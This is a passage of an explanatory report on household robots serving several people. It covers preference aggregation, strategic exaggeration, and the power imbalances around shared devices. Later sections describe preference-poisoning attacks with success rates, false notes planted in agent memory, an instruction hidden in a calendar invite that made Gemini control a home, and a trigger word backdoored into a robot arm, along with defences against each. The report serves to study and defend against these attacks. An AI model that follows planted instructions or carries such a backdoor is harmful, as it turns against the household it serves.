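| Lowest score | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Number of first choices | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The robot vacuums in the morning if it chooses the time with the highest total, in the afternoon if it protects whoever is worst off, and in the evening if it follows the majority.

Adding up the scores accounts for how much Ana cares, but it assumes that her 10 and Ben's 5 are on the same scale, which the robot can't check. Protecting the worst-off person gives the most influence to whoever is hardest to please. Majority voting needs no common scale, but if Ben and Cara usually agree, Ana will usually lose. A maker that builds in any of these rules therefore favors some people in this flat over others.

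The three may also work out that they can change the result by giving false scores. If Ben reports 10 for the evening instead of 5, its total rises to 15 and it wins. By their honest scores, Ben gains 3 points and Ana loses 10. A rule that protects the worst-off person doesn't prevent this either, since Ana could then get her morning slot by falsely scoring the afternoon 0.

### Why exaggeration pays

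*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) analyses this problem mathematically. In an ordinary assistance game, a robot works for one person whose reward function it doesn't know at first. The two share a goal, so the person benefits from teaching the robot honestly. With several people, the robot tries to maximise some combination of their rewards, such as the total or the lowest, while each person tries to maximise their own. The best thing for each person to teach the robot then depends on what the others are teaching it.

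The researchers applied a theorem about voting that Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s. Suppose that teaching the robot has almost no effect on people's lives except through what the robot does later, and that the robot's rule involves no chance. Then, to guarantee that nobody can gain by reacting to what the others teach, the rule must either allow just two outcomes or let one person decide.

People can exaggerate in demonstrations too. Suppose a cooking robot copies the average of what Ana and Ben do. Ana puts one teaspoon of chilli in a stew and Ben likes three, so if both cook honestly, the robot will use two. Ben can do better with this formula:

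best demonstration = number of people × what you want − total of what the others demonstrate

He adds five teaspoons (2 × 3 − 1), and the robot settles on three. In a follow-up under the same title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed that a computer can quickly find the demonstration that most effectively misleads a widely used family of learning methods.

But Ben also has to eat the stew he cooks. Fickinger and colleagues proposed relying on consequences like this to keep people honest. If people care enough about the results of their own demonstrations, relative to what the robot does afterwards, honesty becomes their best strategy. The researchers also considered a vote among three people on three options. A third of possible preferences gave a voter some reason to misreport. That share fell to a ninth when voters also had to live with the option they had voted for and cared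 about it as much as the group's decision.

The protection is weak if the robot will be cooking for years, because Ben can eat one painful stew and then get hundreds that suit his taste. If he can tap a thumbs-down in an app instead, he avoids even that discomfort.

Even honest teaching may not be enough. Fickinger and colleagues proved that a robot that learns only each person's favourite can keep choosing badly, however long it watches. In the flat, it would count one vote for the morning and two for the evening, and would never learn that the afternoon suits everyone fairly well. One of their remedies is for the robot to refuse each person any option they have already chosen. People then have to reveal their second and third choices, but not how strongly they feel.

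### Several people merged into one

A robot may also combine people's preferences without anyone having chosen a rule for doing so. In the mug example, after two contradictory answers, the robot arm's best guess was that its owner had balanced tastes. If a hurried woman gave one answer and her cautious husband gave the other, that guess describes neither of them.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as information that affects people's answers but never reaches the learner. In a shared home, this can include who gave the answer. The paper also proves that the standard Bradley–Terry method, given unlimited comparisons from a mixed group, ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

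If Ana, Ben and Cara always answer according to their scores, the evening wins 67% of its comparisons, the afternoon 50% and the morning 33%. The robot therefore vacuums in the evening, which Ana scored at 0. Her answer counts as much as Ben's, although she cares far more about the time.

In a larger household, the result can depend on which options the robot asks about. Suppose three of five housemates rank the morning first, 2 pm second and 3 pm third, while the other two rank 2 pm first, 3 pm second and the morning third.

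| Option | Comparisons won if the robot asks about two options | Comparisons won if it asks about all three |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 60% | 60% |
| 2 pm | 40% | 70% |
| 3 pm | Not offered | 20% |

Nobody has changed their mind, but including 3 pm makes 2 pm the winner, because all five housemates prefer 2 pm to 3 pm. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe this sensitivity to near-duplicates as a particular problem for language models, which produce many versions of the same answer. Robot software that generates the movements it asks people about could have the same problem. If it happens to produce many similar versions of one movement, those versions could determine whose preference the robot follows when a family disagrees.

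Halpern and colleagues also point out that developers often replace individual answers with the majority answer to each question before training. The morning would then win again, because it beats each of the other times by three votes to two. This step would therefore change when the robot vacuums, even if an engineer meant it only to remove noise from the data.

Borda count has an advantage for a household because it tends to favour options that most people find acceptable over those that divide them. Critics usually complain that it favours bland choices.

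Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that the data lack something, such as who was answering. They tested the idea on ratings of chatbot answers, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the method detected the conflict between the two goals. When the range is wide, a home robot could find out who wants what before it changes the schedule.

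### Turning preferences into arguments

Scores and votes leave out people's reasons. In November 2025, Civit and colleagues proposed a method in which the robot weighs those reasons, using a technique called gradual argumentation. In their example, a robot tests older people for frailty, for instance by checking their balance. If a test goes wrong, the caregiver may want to repeat it when the patient doesn't, or the other way round.

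The method represents the dispute as a diagram of arguments, which include the two options ("repeat" and "don't repeat"), the users' reasons and the robot's observations. Arrows show which arguments support or attack others. For example, the patient's argument "I'm short on time" supports "don't repeat" and attacks "repeat".

Every argument starts with a base score between 0 and 1, and the two options start equal. The robot then calculates each argument's final strength:

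net support = total strength of supporters − total strength of attackers

If net support is positive, strength = base + (1 − base) × net² / (1 + net²)

If it is zero or negative, strength = base − base × net² / (1 + net²)

Support moves an argument towards 1 and attacks move it towards 0. The robot chooses the option with the greater final strength.

In the researchers' first example, every base score is 0.5. The caregiver wants to repeat failed tests because the robot sometimes measures badly and because patients deserve a second chance. The patient is short on time. The patient then loses balance during the balance test, which activates a new argument that there is a risk of falling. The loss of balance also supports this argument, raising its strength from 0.5 to 0.6.

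| | Net support for "repeat" | Strength of "repeat" | Strength of "don't repeat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the balance test | 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| After the patient loses balance | 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 | 0.495 | 0.505 |

The robot changes its decision at once, without retraining. It could also explain to the caregiver, who has now lost, that the patient's lack of time wasn't enough to prevent a repeat, but that adding the risk of falling was. The caregiver can then respond that someone is available to watch for falls, a point in the diagram that attacks the risk of falling. With a base score of 0.5, this point would bring both options to exactly 0.5, and the robot could ask the two people for more information to break the tie.

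In a more complicated dispute, the robot can calculate how much each arrow contributed. In the larger of the researchers' two scenarios, with every argument active, the risk of falling lowers the strength of "repeat" by 0.15. The patient's loss of balance, which acts only through that risk, lowers it by about 0.01. An explanation could mention the risk of falling and leave out the loss of balance. Civit and colleagues have not yet built the part that would turn these numbers into an explanation.

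### Problems with weighing reasons

The caregiver was winning at first because two reasons outweighed one. If the caregiver had given only one, the options would have tied. The method therefore favours people who are good at thinking of reasons, and in a family those are more likely to be the parents than a four-year-old.

The outcome also depends on how the designer draws the diagram. Suppose that, before the balance test, the patient adds two more reasons for not repeating it: another appointment and a waiting relative. The patient now has three reasons to the caregiver's two but still loses, by 0.471 to 0.529, because the diagram treats the new reasons as support for "I'm short on time." They raise the strength of that one argument from 0.5 to only 0.75. If the designer had connected them directly to the options, the patient would have won.

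People can also sway the robot by exaggerating. In the researchers' second example, the caregiver is too busy to repeat tests and gives that reason a base score of 0.9, while the patient wants an accurate result and gives that reason 0.7. The robot decides not to repeat the tests, but it would have repeated them if the patient had claimed 1.0. Civit and colleagues suggest adding a safety layer to detect such manipulation. They also consider giving more weight to caregivers' arguments about health, which may be better informed, but warn that this could override the patient's autonomy.

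The researchers developed the system's arguments in design sessions with healthcare professionals and care recipients, then had a computer work through every combination of them. When the caregiver wanted to repeat a test and the patient didn't, there were 262,144 combinations. The robot decided against repeating the test in 83.2% of them, in favour in 13.4%, and reached a tie in the rest. Without the arguments about falling, the results were much closer, with 49.5% against and 39.2% in favour. No caregiver or patient has used the system to settle a dispute.

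These percentages show that the diagram produces cautious decisions about falls, as its designers intended. They don't show how often real disputes would end each way, because the risk of falling was active in 94% of the combinations, which is hardly typical of a household. At home, the robot would also have to recognise arguments in ordinary conversation and work out which ones conflict. The researchers left that for future work and suggested that language models could help.

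### Other ways to share a robot

The robot can avoid some disputes by keeping a separate profile for each person, as PAHF does with its written notes. It can fold Ana's towels in thirds and Ben's in half. Separate profiles don't help with the vacuuming, because all three people live with the same noise. The robot also has to recognise who is speaking or whose towel it is holding, so it may need to store the faces or voices of visitors who never agreed to that.

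Ownership could settle some of the remaining disagreements. Cara would decide what happens in her bedroom and to her books, and the robot would need a shared rule only for the kitchen and living room. But noise from Cara's bedroom reaches Ben's, and legal ownership can put the wrong person in charge. Participants in *Strangers in the Room* (2020), a study of ethical concerns about smart homes, worried about the power landlords could have as administrators of devices in tenants' homes.

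Giving priority to the account holder is the simplest rule to build, and it makes one person clearly responsible for the robot's instructions. Researchers can adopt it almost by accident. *COMMET* (2025) describes a home robot that handles four kinds of interruption, including a command from a second person while it is working. A language model uses five earlier cases to predict how "the user" would want the robot to respond. The second person's wishes therefore matter only as far as the user would allow.

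Taking turns treats people equally, and whoever has the turn gains nothing by lying. This is consistent with Gibbard's theorem, because one person decides each time. But taking turns can be wasteful. If Ana, Ben and Cara each choose the vacuuming time for one week in three, then over three weeks Ana gets 10 points and Ben and Cara get 12 each, counting one score per week. If the robot vacuumed every afternoon, all three would get 12. Turns also don't suit decisions that people can't reverse, such as whether to throw out a sofa.

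The robot could ask the family. People can then find solutions that weren't among the options, such as vacuuming Ana's room in the morning and the rest later. Frequent questions would become tiresome, though, and the robot may hear only from whoever is at home or speaks loudest.

*A User-Centric Evaluation of Smart Home Resolution Approaches for Conflicts Between Routines* (Zaidi, Yang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 197 people who owned smart devices or were interested in them. No single way of resolving conflicts between automatic routines satisfied people in every situation, and their expectations often depended on their personal values. In one of the paper's examples, a fire alarm unlocks the front door at 8:59 pm and a bedtime routine locks it again at 9. Obeying the latest command is reasonable for a lamp, but here it could trap someone in a fire. The survey didn't cover conflicts between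 people, but a rule for resolving those would probably depend on the situation too.

Even if a family agrees on a rule, the robot may not follow it. In *RobotValues*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) tested ten models used in robotics on 8,707 household scenarios in which different actions served different values. In one, a robot can either mop up a spill or comfort a crying woman. By default, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. When the researchers told the models to prioritise a value that conflicted with their usual choice, the models picked a suitable action only 13% to 25% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed at random.

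Further training raised one small model's score on such conflicts from 18% to 78%. The scenarios and images were computer-generated, and the models chose from written lists of actions. In the LIBERO-PeRM tests of robot movement, the policy given two contradictory preferences did not consistently favour either.

### Who controls shared devices now

Robots with arms haven't been in homes long enough for long studies of who controls them, but researchers have studied shared smart devices for years. In *Who's In Control?*, Geeng and Roesner (2019) examined how people interact in smart homes with several users. Research since then has found that whoever installs a device generally decides how it is used.

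*We Just Use What They Give Us* (Koshy, Park and colleagues, 2021) calls the people who set up a smart home "pilots" and the others "passengers". Its survey and interviews showed that this division was common. Homes reflected the pilots' values, which made it harder for passengers to fit the devices into their daily lives. The division can come from the software as much as from the family. A participant in *Control in Context* (2026) said his wife couldn't change any routine he had added in one manufacturer's app.

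A robot that learns could make this worse. The pilot is likely to know how to correct it and to do so more often than the others. If Ana makes 30 corrections while Ben and Cara make five each, three quarters of the robot's feedback will come from Ana, even though nobody has given her priority. The robot could give equal weight to each person instead of each correction, but only if it can identify who made each one. Many shared devices don't keep track of that. Participants in *Strangers in the Room* mentioned smart televisions that couldn't tell their owners apart and speakers that kept everyone's requests in a single log.

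### People with little say

Ana, Ben and Cara at least have equal standing. For *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron*, He, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 domestic workers in Britain, including nannies and carers, who had smart cameras or speakers both at work and at home. They had little or no control over the devices in their employers' homes. One had worked in a house with a camera in her bedroom. Some felt unable to refuse such jobs because they feared losing their visa or future work, so their agreement was barely voluntary.

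Another worker found a previous employee's data still stored in the household's system and wondered, "if her name is still stored, what about mine?" A robot that remembers preferences could store much more about a carer, such as when she rests and how she lifts a patient, and her employer would decide whether to delete it. Workers did see some benefits in being recorded, such as having evidence in a dispute about a child's care. The study relied on workers' accounts and included no interviews with employers, and none of the devices was a robot.

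Some of the same workers also had little control at home. One participant's father was the only person who could manage, delete or share the family's camera recordings. "He sees himself as the head of the family," the participant said. A rule that favours the account holder would give a father like this control of the robot too.

Children depend on adults to speak for them. Some employers asked their nannies to review what children aged about 6 to 12 had said to a smart speaker, and one nanny felt this intruded on the child's privacy as well as her own. A robot could give children a say over their own things, for example by asking a six-year-old before it dismantles a Lego castle, but parents would still need to be able to overrule their children about bedtime.

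Guests may not know what the robot has learned to do or record. Cobb, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021), in *I would have to evaluate their objections*, ran five focus groups on the tensions between device owners and "incidental users", who encounter devices that someone else owns and configures. *On the Principle of Accountability* (2020) recommends guest accounts that people can set up discreetly, to avoid awkwardness. A plumber who comes for an hour is unlikely to want an account, although one would suit a friend staying for a week.

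None of the rules in this section work under coercive control, in which one partner dominates the other through threats, monitoring and isolation. A woman who is afraid of her partner may give whatever scores he wants, use her turn as he tells her to, and agree with him when the robot asks. A live-in nanny gave He and colleagues a similar account. She had handed her phone to her employer because she had seen a co-worker slapped over the same demand. The researchers also cite research on domestic violence survivors that found opaque devices, shared ownership and weak legal support made it harder to detect and stop abuse through a smart home.

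Explanations can put someone already at risk from a partner in more danger. With the argumentation method, the person who is overruled sees the reasons for the decision, and in a home with two adults it is obvious whose reasons they were. If the robot stays out of the bedroom because a woman said she felt watched, her partner shouldn't be able to read that in the robot's notes.

A maker could exempt a few requests from bargaining between household members. Anyone in a room, with or without an account, could send the robot out or stop it recording, and the robot would keep no record of who had asked. But an abusive carer could use the same command to avoid being recorded, and a frail person may depend on the robot to detect a fall. The maker would have to allow exceptions for such cases, and the account holder will usually set them up.

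## Malicious users and poisoned feedback

Preference poisoning means giving a robot false feedback on purpose so that it learns what the attacker wants. Anyone who can rate or correct the robot can do this. Ben did it mildly when he exaggerated his score for evening vacuuming. Someone who wants to cause damage or sell the family a brand of detergent can use the same buttons.

False feedback can look the same as honest feedback. Suppose a woman who uses a wheelchair wants her robot to leave drinking glasses at the edge of the table, where she can reach them. A former flatmate who still has the robot's app on his phone wants her glasses to fall and break, so he gives the same answers she does. The robot receives identical data from both people, and there is no correct answer to check it against.

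### Changing a small share of the answers

*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a few false answers can distort a reward function learned with the Bradley–Terry model. The paper's language model is small by current standards, but robots still learn from comparisons in much the same way.

The attacker can reverse a limited number of answers already in the data, but can't add comparisons or alter the behaviours that people compared. The limit on reversals is realistic because fake accounts, infected phones and bribed annotators all cost money.

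The attacker has one of two aims. Promotion raises the reward of a chosen behaviour, and demotion lowers it. To make the task as hard as possible, the researchers promoted whatever the honest reward function ranked last and demoted whatever it ranked first. They counted a promotion as 100% successful if the chosen behaviour ended up scoring at least as high as all the others. The table shows the best promotion attack in each setting:

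| Setting | Answers changed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model safety | 0.3% | 100% |
| Product recommendations | 1% | 60–70% |
| Product recommendations | 5% | 100% |
| Simulated hopping robot | 5% | Over 60% |
| Simulated hopping robot | 10% | About 90% |
| Simulated reaching arm and walking robot | 10% | Just over 50% |
| Atari games, played from screen images | 5% | Nearly 50% |

The safety dataset had about 30,000 entries, so 0.3% is around 90 answers. Wu and colleagues explain that so few changes had a large effect because the dataset contained many nearly identical responses. They also trained a language model with the distorted rewards. After they changed 1% of the answers, the model gave the attacker's chosen response 93% of the time, up from less than 1%.

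The simulated robots, which are closest to a household robot, resisted promotion better. Demotion was easier, and for the hopping robot it almost always worked with 1% of the answers changed. An attacker in a home might therefore do more harm by teaching a robot to stop fetching someone's tablets than by teaching it something new. But in the robot tests, the simulator's score rather than a person decided which movement was better, so the answers were more consistent than a family's would be.

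Simple reward functions were also harder to distort. For product recommendations, an attacker had to poison 10% of the answers to succeed completely against a weighted sum, twice as many as against a neural network. This favours the short lists of features used in the early robot-arm studies, although those lists often left out what the owner cared about.

The attack was hard to detect because the reward functions predicted unseen answers almost as well after it as before. An engineer could attribute even a ten-point drop in accuracy to people's ordinary differences in taste.

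Wu and colleagues then tried four existing defences. Two remove answers that look statistically odd, one removes the answers that the trained model fits worst, and the fourth, ALIBI, randomises the data so that the model depends less on any single answer. They could run only three of these on the language model, and none had a significant effect. Among the simulated robots, ALIBI helped with the hopper and the walker but not with the reaching arm. It did best on recommendations with 10% of the answers changed, cutting the success rate of promotion from 100% to about 60% and of demotion to about 40%.

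### How many false answers an attacker needs

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) examines mathematically how the danger changes as a company collects more data, which experiments like these don't show. It proves upper and lower limits on how many comparisons an attacker must add to produce a particular policy. It assumes the attacker knows everything about the robot's environment and adds new comparisons instead of reversing old ones.

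The number of false comparisons an attacker needs grows in proportion to the number of honest ones, according to a summary in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026). If an attack needs 1,000 false comparisons against 20,000 honest ones, it will need about 2,000 against 40,000.

Yang and colleagues themselves studied reversed answers in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without first learning a reward function. They proved a minimum for an attacker with a particular policy in mind:

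changed answers needed ≥ (pull of the honest answers − error the attacker accepts) ÷ most that one change can cancel

The pull is how strongly the honest answers would move the policy away from the attacker's goal during training. If the pull is 12, changing one answer cancels at most 0.2 of it, and the attacker accepts no error, then the attacker must change at least 60 answers. The attacker cannot achieve some goals with any number of changes, because the attacker can only reverse comparisons that people have already made. The researchers also derived checks that can show, for a given dataset and goal, that no attack below a certain size will work.

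These proofs cover simple policies built on weighted features, not the large neural networks that control modern robots. Yang and colleagues tested their methods on artificial data and on people's preferences about text.

Experiments with larger models are less reassuring about whether honest votes protect a model by outnumbering false ones. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that an ordinary user could change a language model for everyone with only prompts and up or down votes. They mixed 100 false votes about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones. After training, the model picked the false headline in a multiple-choice test 73% of the time, compared with 34% without false votes. The number of false votes mattered far more than their share of the data.

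This result is compatible with the proofs because the two concern different situations. In the proofs, honest answers work against the attacker's goal. Hillel and colleagues suggest that most of the honest votes in their experiment were unrelated to the false ones and so couldn't cancel them. A home robot's maker may receive 100,000 honest ratings of how the robot carries plates, which an attacker would struggle to outweigh, but only a handful about what it should do when a stranger asks it to unlock the front door.

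The votes had much less effect when the model answered in its own words. In a preliminary test with 5,000 false votes out of 10,000, only 16% of its open-ended answers contained the false content. Unsafe programming habits were an exception, appearing in 60% of solutions after 200 false votes out of 2,000. The researchers think it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it something new. A robot can already move fast, so false votes in favour of rushing would probably work as they did for unsafe programming habits.

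None of these four studies used a household robot, so we can still only guess, from text models and simulations, whether a few hundred false ratings could change how a real robot handles a knife.

### Forty answers in one home

A robot that learns in one home has very little data. If it has recorded 40 answers, one false answer is 2.5% of the total, well above the share that was enough to distort the language-model safety data.

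The robot that carries a mug to the sofa shows why this comparison can mislead. Suppose its cautious owner has answered the question about path A and path B 40 times, choosing the wider path B 34 times. The robot considers the same three kinds of owner as before. An attacker now changes some of the "B" answers to "A":

| Answers changed | Share of the data | Robot's belief that the owner is cautious |
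|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 10% | 74% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 39% |

One false answer makes almost no difference, because the other 39 concern the same preference. After five false answers, the robot assigns a higher probability to its owner caring equally about speed and space. It would still choose path B, but it might rush on other trips.

A real owner's 40 answers would cover many subjects. If only one answer is about where to leave glasses, the former flatmate can replace all the evidence on that subject by changing it.

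The attacker needs access, which usually means being in the house or having an account. The damage also stays in that home. The woman may not know why her glasses keep breaking, but she can at least see where the robot puts them.

A visitor to a home can attack its robot without touching the software. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes how printed stickers in a home can make a household robot agent mistake one object for another. The mistake enters the robot's map of the house, so the robot keeps going to the wrong object for the rest of the task. The stickers aren't false feedback, but a robot that learned from the failed task could draw the wrong lesson.

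### Many homes and hijacked robots

Suppose 100,000 homes each contribute 40 answers to a shared model, so that each home supplies 0.001% of the data. An attacker would need to control 5,000 homes to change 5% of the answers, the level at which the simulated hopping robot became vulnerable.

Attackers need far fewer homes to corrupt feedback about rare situations. If only 200 answers in the whole fleet concern strangers at the front door, five homes that give 40 false answers each could match them. Wu and colleagues make a similar point about paid annotators. The full dataset behind their language-model experiment has about 330,000 question-and-answer pairs, but only 70 people labelled them, so four dishonest annotators could corrupt nearly 6% of the pairs.

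Buying 5,000 robots at NEO's price would cost $100 million, but hijacking them could cost very little. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new DJI vacuum with a game controller and found that DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could have watched through their cameras, listened through their microphones and drawn up floor plans of strangers' homes, but he reported the flaw. OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026) adds that the flaw allowed remote control and that DJI has issued a fix.

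In the example above, 7,000 homes would supply 7% of the answers. The comparison is loose because Azdoufal had access to cameras and controls, not to feedback that trains a shared model. But if a server treats a stranger as the owner, it will probably accept the stranger's ratings too.

Other robots have had similar flaws. Mirchandani's *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk* (July 2026) reports a weakness in SharkNinja's cloud service that affected millions of devices and could expose cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes how the security researcher Olivier Laflamme took full control of a Unitree G1 humanoid over Bluetooth without a password. The site considers the practical risk to most British households small for now. None of these reports describes an attacker using a hijacked robot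 to give false feedback. Someone with full control of a humanoid has more direct ways to cause harm, but the effects of false feedback could remain after the security flaw is fixed.

### False notes in a robot's memory

In a system like PAHF, a single remark can replace an old preference, so an attacker may need only one false remark to change the preference memory.

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks on two software agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. The attacker could only place text where the agent would come across it, such as in an email or on a web page. The attacks succeeded about half the time on average. Agents that stored and consulted notes more readily were easier to attack, which is a problem for a robot designed to remember its owner's preferences.

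The agents had no reliable record of where each note came from, so they treated a stored sentence from a stranger's web page as their own knowledge. Filters for suspicious commands also missed some attacks, because a false note can be phrased as an ordinary statement of fact, such as "She likes her glasses at the edge of the table."

Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 attempts by 31 legitimate companies to make AI assistants remember them as trusted sources. The companies hid the instructions behind buttons that offered to summarise a page. Microsoft did not count how many attempts succeeded, and some assistants have since become harder to manipulate this way. A household robot that orders cleaning products would be an obvious target for the same kind of advertising.

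False notes can also weaken a safeguard. In *AgentLAB* (2026), researchers hid text in emails, program code and product pages, and agents stored it as the user's preferences. When a harmful request came later, the false preferences made it seem acceptable. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) warns that a similar note in a robot's personalised memory could make the robot repeat an unsafe movement.

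In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), researchers used an instruction planted in a calendar invitation to make Google's Gemini assistant open windows, switch on a boiler and turn on lights in a home. They rated the consequences as minor because the resident could easily reverse them. But a robot with arms can do things that nobody can reverse, such as throwing away a letter.

Reported success rates for these attacks can overstate how often they would work in practice. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that some experiments measure only how often a note affects an agent once it is in memory. If half of all attempts plant a note and 60% of planted notes change what the agent does, the whole attack works 30% of the time. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) adds that some well-known attacks assume the attacker has direct access to the memory or can store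 hundreds of copies of the same text, and simply removing duplicates would prevent the latter.

Homes may also be easier targets because a guest can talk to the robot as a user would, and everyone's remarks may go into the same set of notes. Dash and colleagues left out both attackers who can speak as the user and memories that several people share.

### Checking who is speaking

The most obvious defence is to accept feedback only from people the robot recognises. This would stop a stranger who calls out an instruction through an open window, but not a former flatmate whose account is still active or a hijacker who controls the recognition software.

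Recognition can also wrongly reject honest users. The robot may not recognize someone whose speech has changed after a stroke, just when they most need it to learn new habits. The household needs another way to confirm that person's identity, such as a code or a relative's approval, but the person might forget the code or the relative might refuse.

Keeping a separate memory for each user, as PAHF does, limits how far a false note can spread. *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy* extends this idea from notes to movements.

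In this 2025 study, each user has a digital key, and the robot uses what it learned from that user only when it has the matching key. The researchers tested this with a robot that assembled sandwiches to each person's order. They designed the method for privacy and did not test it against an attacker, but it might keep one user's teaching from affecting how the robot serves another. This separation is a drawback when users share a preference. If the woman's carer and her sister also use the robot, she needs it to leave the glasses within reach whichever of them gives the instruction.

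*MemPoison* (2026) recommends stricter checks on what an agent stores and how it uses stored notes. A robot could, for example, refuse to store a preference it had only read, and label every other note with the speaker and the date. An owner who can't speak easily and relies on written messages would need an exception.

### Limiting one person's influence

A company can reduce the effect of hijacked accounts by limiting how much each home contributes to the shared model. In the example of strangers at the front door, a limit of one answer per home on that subject would raise the number of homes the attacker needs from five to 200. But the limit would also give someone who faces the problem every day no more influence than someone who has never thought about it.

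Wu and colleagues recommend asking many people the same question and keeping the majority's answer. If 10% of all homes give false answers and five randomly chosen homes answer each question, the false answer will win a majority less than 1% of the time. But the vote can't distinguish false answers from uncommon preferences, so if 10% of homes honestly want glasses at the edge of the table, their answer will also win less than 1% of the time.

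*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes the first training method designed to resist deliberately reversed answers in DPO. The company discards the comparisons that could do the most damage if someone had reversed them, without trying to identify which answers are false. A gentler version keeps every comparison but gives the most influential ones less weight. The company has to estimate the largest number of false answers it might face.

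The researchers proved a limit on how far the attack and the defence together can shift training. For example, suppose at most one of 40 comparisons has a false answer, and that reversing the most influential comparison would shift the total by 2 units and reversing the next by 1.

| | Largest average shift |
|---|---|
| No defence, one false answer | 2/40 = 0.05 |
| Defence: effect of discarding honest evidence | (1 + 2)/40 = 0.075 |
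| Defence: effect of a false answer among the rest | 1/39 = 0.026 |

The simple form of the limit is about 0.10 with the defence, twice the worst case without it. These are upper limits, so the actual shift may be smaller. In the researchers' experiments on text, discarding comparisons helped most when the false answers were concentrated among the influential answers. But based on the proof alone, the owner of a home robot with 40 answers has no reason to prefer the defence.

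The method discards comparisons based on how much the two options differ, regardless of the person's answer, so it doesn't single out people with unusual tastes. But it may still discard the question of whether to put glasses at the edge or in the middle of the table, where the woman could express her wish most clearly.

She would lose much less if the company used these methods only for the shared model and let her own robot keep her preference locally. The methods would still protect other homes from her former flatmate's answers, and her robot could still do as she asks. Only an attacker with access to her own robot would remain a danger to her.

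### Delays, reversals and tests

A robot can wait before acting on new feedback and tell the owner what is about to change. A week's delay would give the woman time to notice the former flatmate's instruction, but it would also hold up legitimate changes. If she had just come home from hospital and given the instruction herself, she would be unable to reach her glasses for that week.

The one-way rule for safety limits would let the robot apply cautious changes immediately and delay only the others. An attacker could exploit this too, for example by telling the robot never to enter the bedroom where someone is waiting for medication. The robot should therefore tell the owner about every change immediately, including those that seem cautious, and let the owner approve delayed changes early.

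Even after a false preference has taken effect, it is easy to delete if the robot stored it as a note. Microsoft advises people to look through their assistant's memories and remove any they don't recognise. But few people will remember every remark they made to a robot months ago, and a relative who tidies up the list might delete a strange but genuine wish.

Restoring an earlier copy of the policy would also erase what it had learned from honest answers since then. Retraining without the false answers would preserve that learning, but only if the company had recorded who gave each answer. A full reset would barely affect owners whose preferences match the factory settings, but those with very different preferences would have to teach their robots almost everything again.

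Companies can also test a new model before they release it, but ordinary tests may miss the problem. Hillel and colleagues' false votes barely changed the language model's scores on general knowledge. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, found the same pattern with a real robot, a low-cost arm that picked up a Lego brick and placed it on a black square. They added a few false demonstrations to 320 honest ones, so that a particular word in the instruction would disable the robot:

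| False demonstrations | Success without the word | Success with the word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | About 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | About 50% | 0% |

A tester who didn't know the word would have found nothing wrong. The word alone impaired even the robot trained only on honest demonstrations, so false demonstrations don't account for the whole drop from 50%. The experiment covered one task on a laboratory bench and used demonstrations instead of preferences. It is most directly relevant to the public collections of recordings that many robot developers share. The researchers calculate that a similar proportion of one such collection would be about 230 false demonstrations, but they don't know whether the attack would work at that scale.

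Better tests would concentrate on rare and dangerous situations, such as those involving knives, medicines or strangers at the door, where there is little honest feedback to outweigh false feedback. They should measure whether the robot's behaviour could hurt someone, because a test for unusual behaviour would flag the woman's robot every time.

If all of this fails, the last barrier is a safety filter that feedback can't change. It could stop a robot with a poisoned policy from carrying a knife towards a child. It would probably still let the robot put a glass near the edge of a table, and if the maker tightened the filter to prevent that, the woman would lose the arrangement she needs.

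## European law on products that keep learning after sale

A maker can choose whether feedback can change the robot's safety limits, but new European Union rules will soon influence that choice. Some set conditions for selling machines that learn, and others determine who pays if one injures someone.

| Law | What it covers | When it applies to home robots |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Compensation for injuries from defective products | Robots that go on the market after 9 December 2026 |
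| Machinery Regulation | Safety requirements for selling machines | From 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, rules on emotion recognition | Systems that infer feelings from faces or voices | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act's safety requirements, moved into the Machinery Regulation | AI that protects people from a machine | By 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive. It requires makers to protect a machine's safety against malicious outsiders, which matters for the hijacked robots described earlier. CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026) asked on behalf of industry for these requirements to be delayed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act in July, did not delay them. The testing company Intertek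 confirms in *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* that they still apply from January.

### Machine or household appliance?

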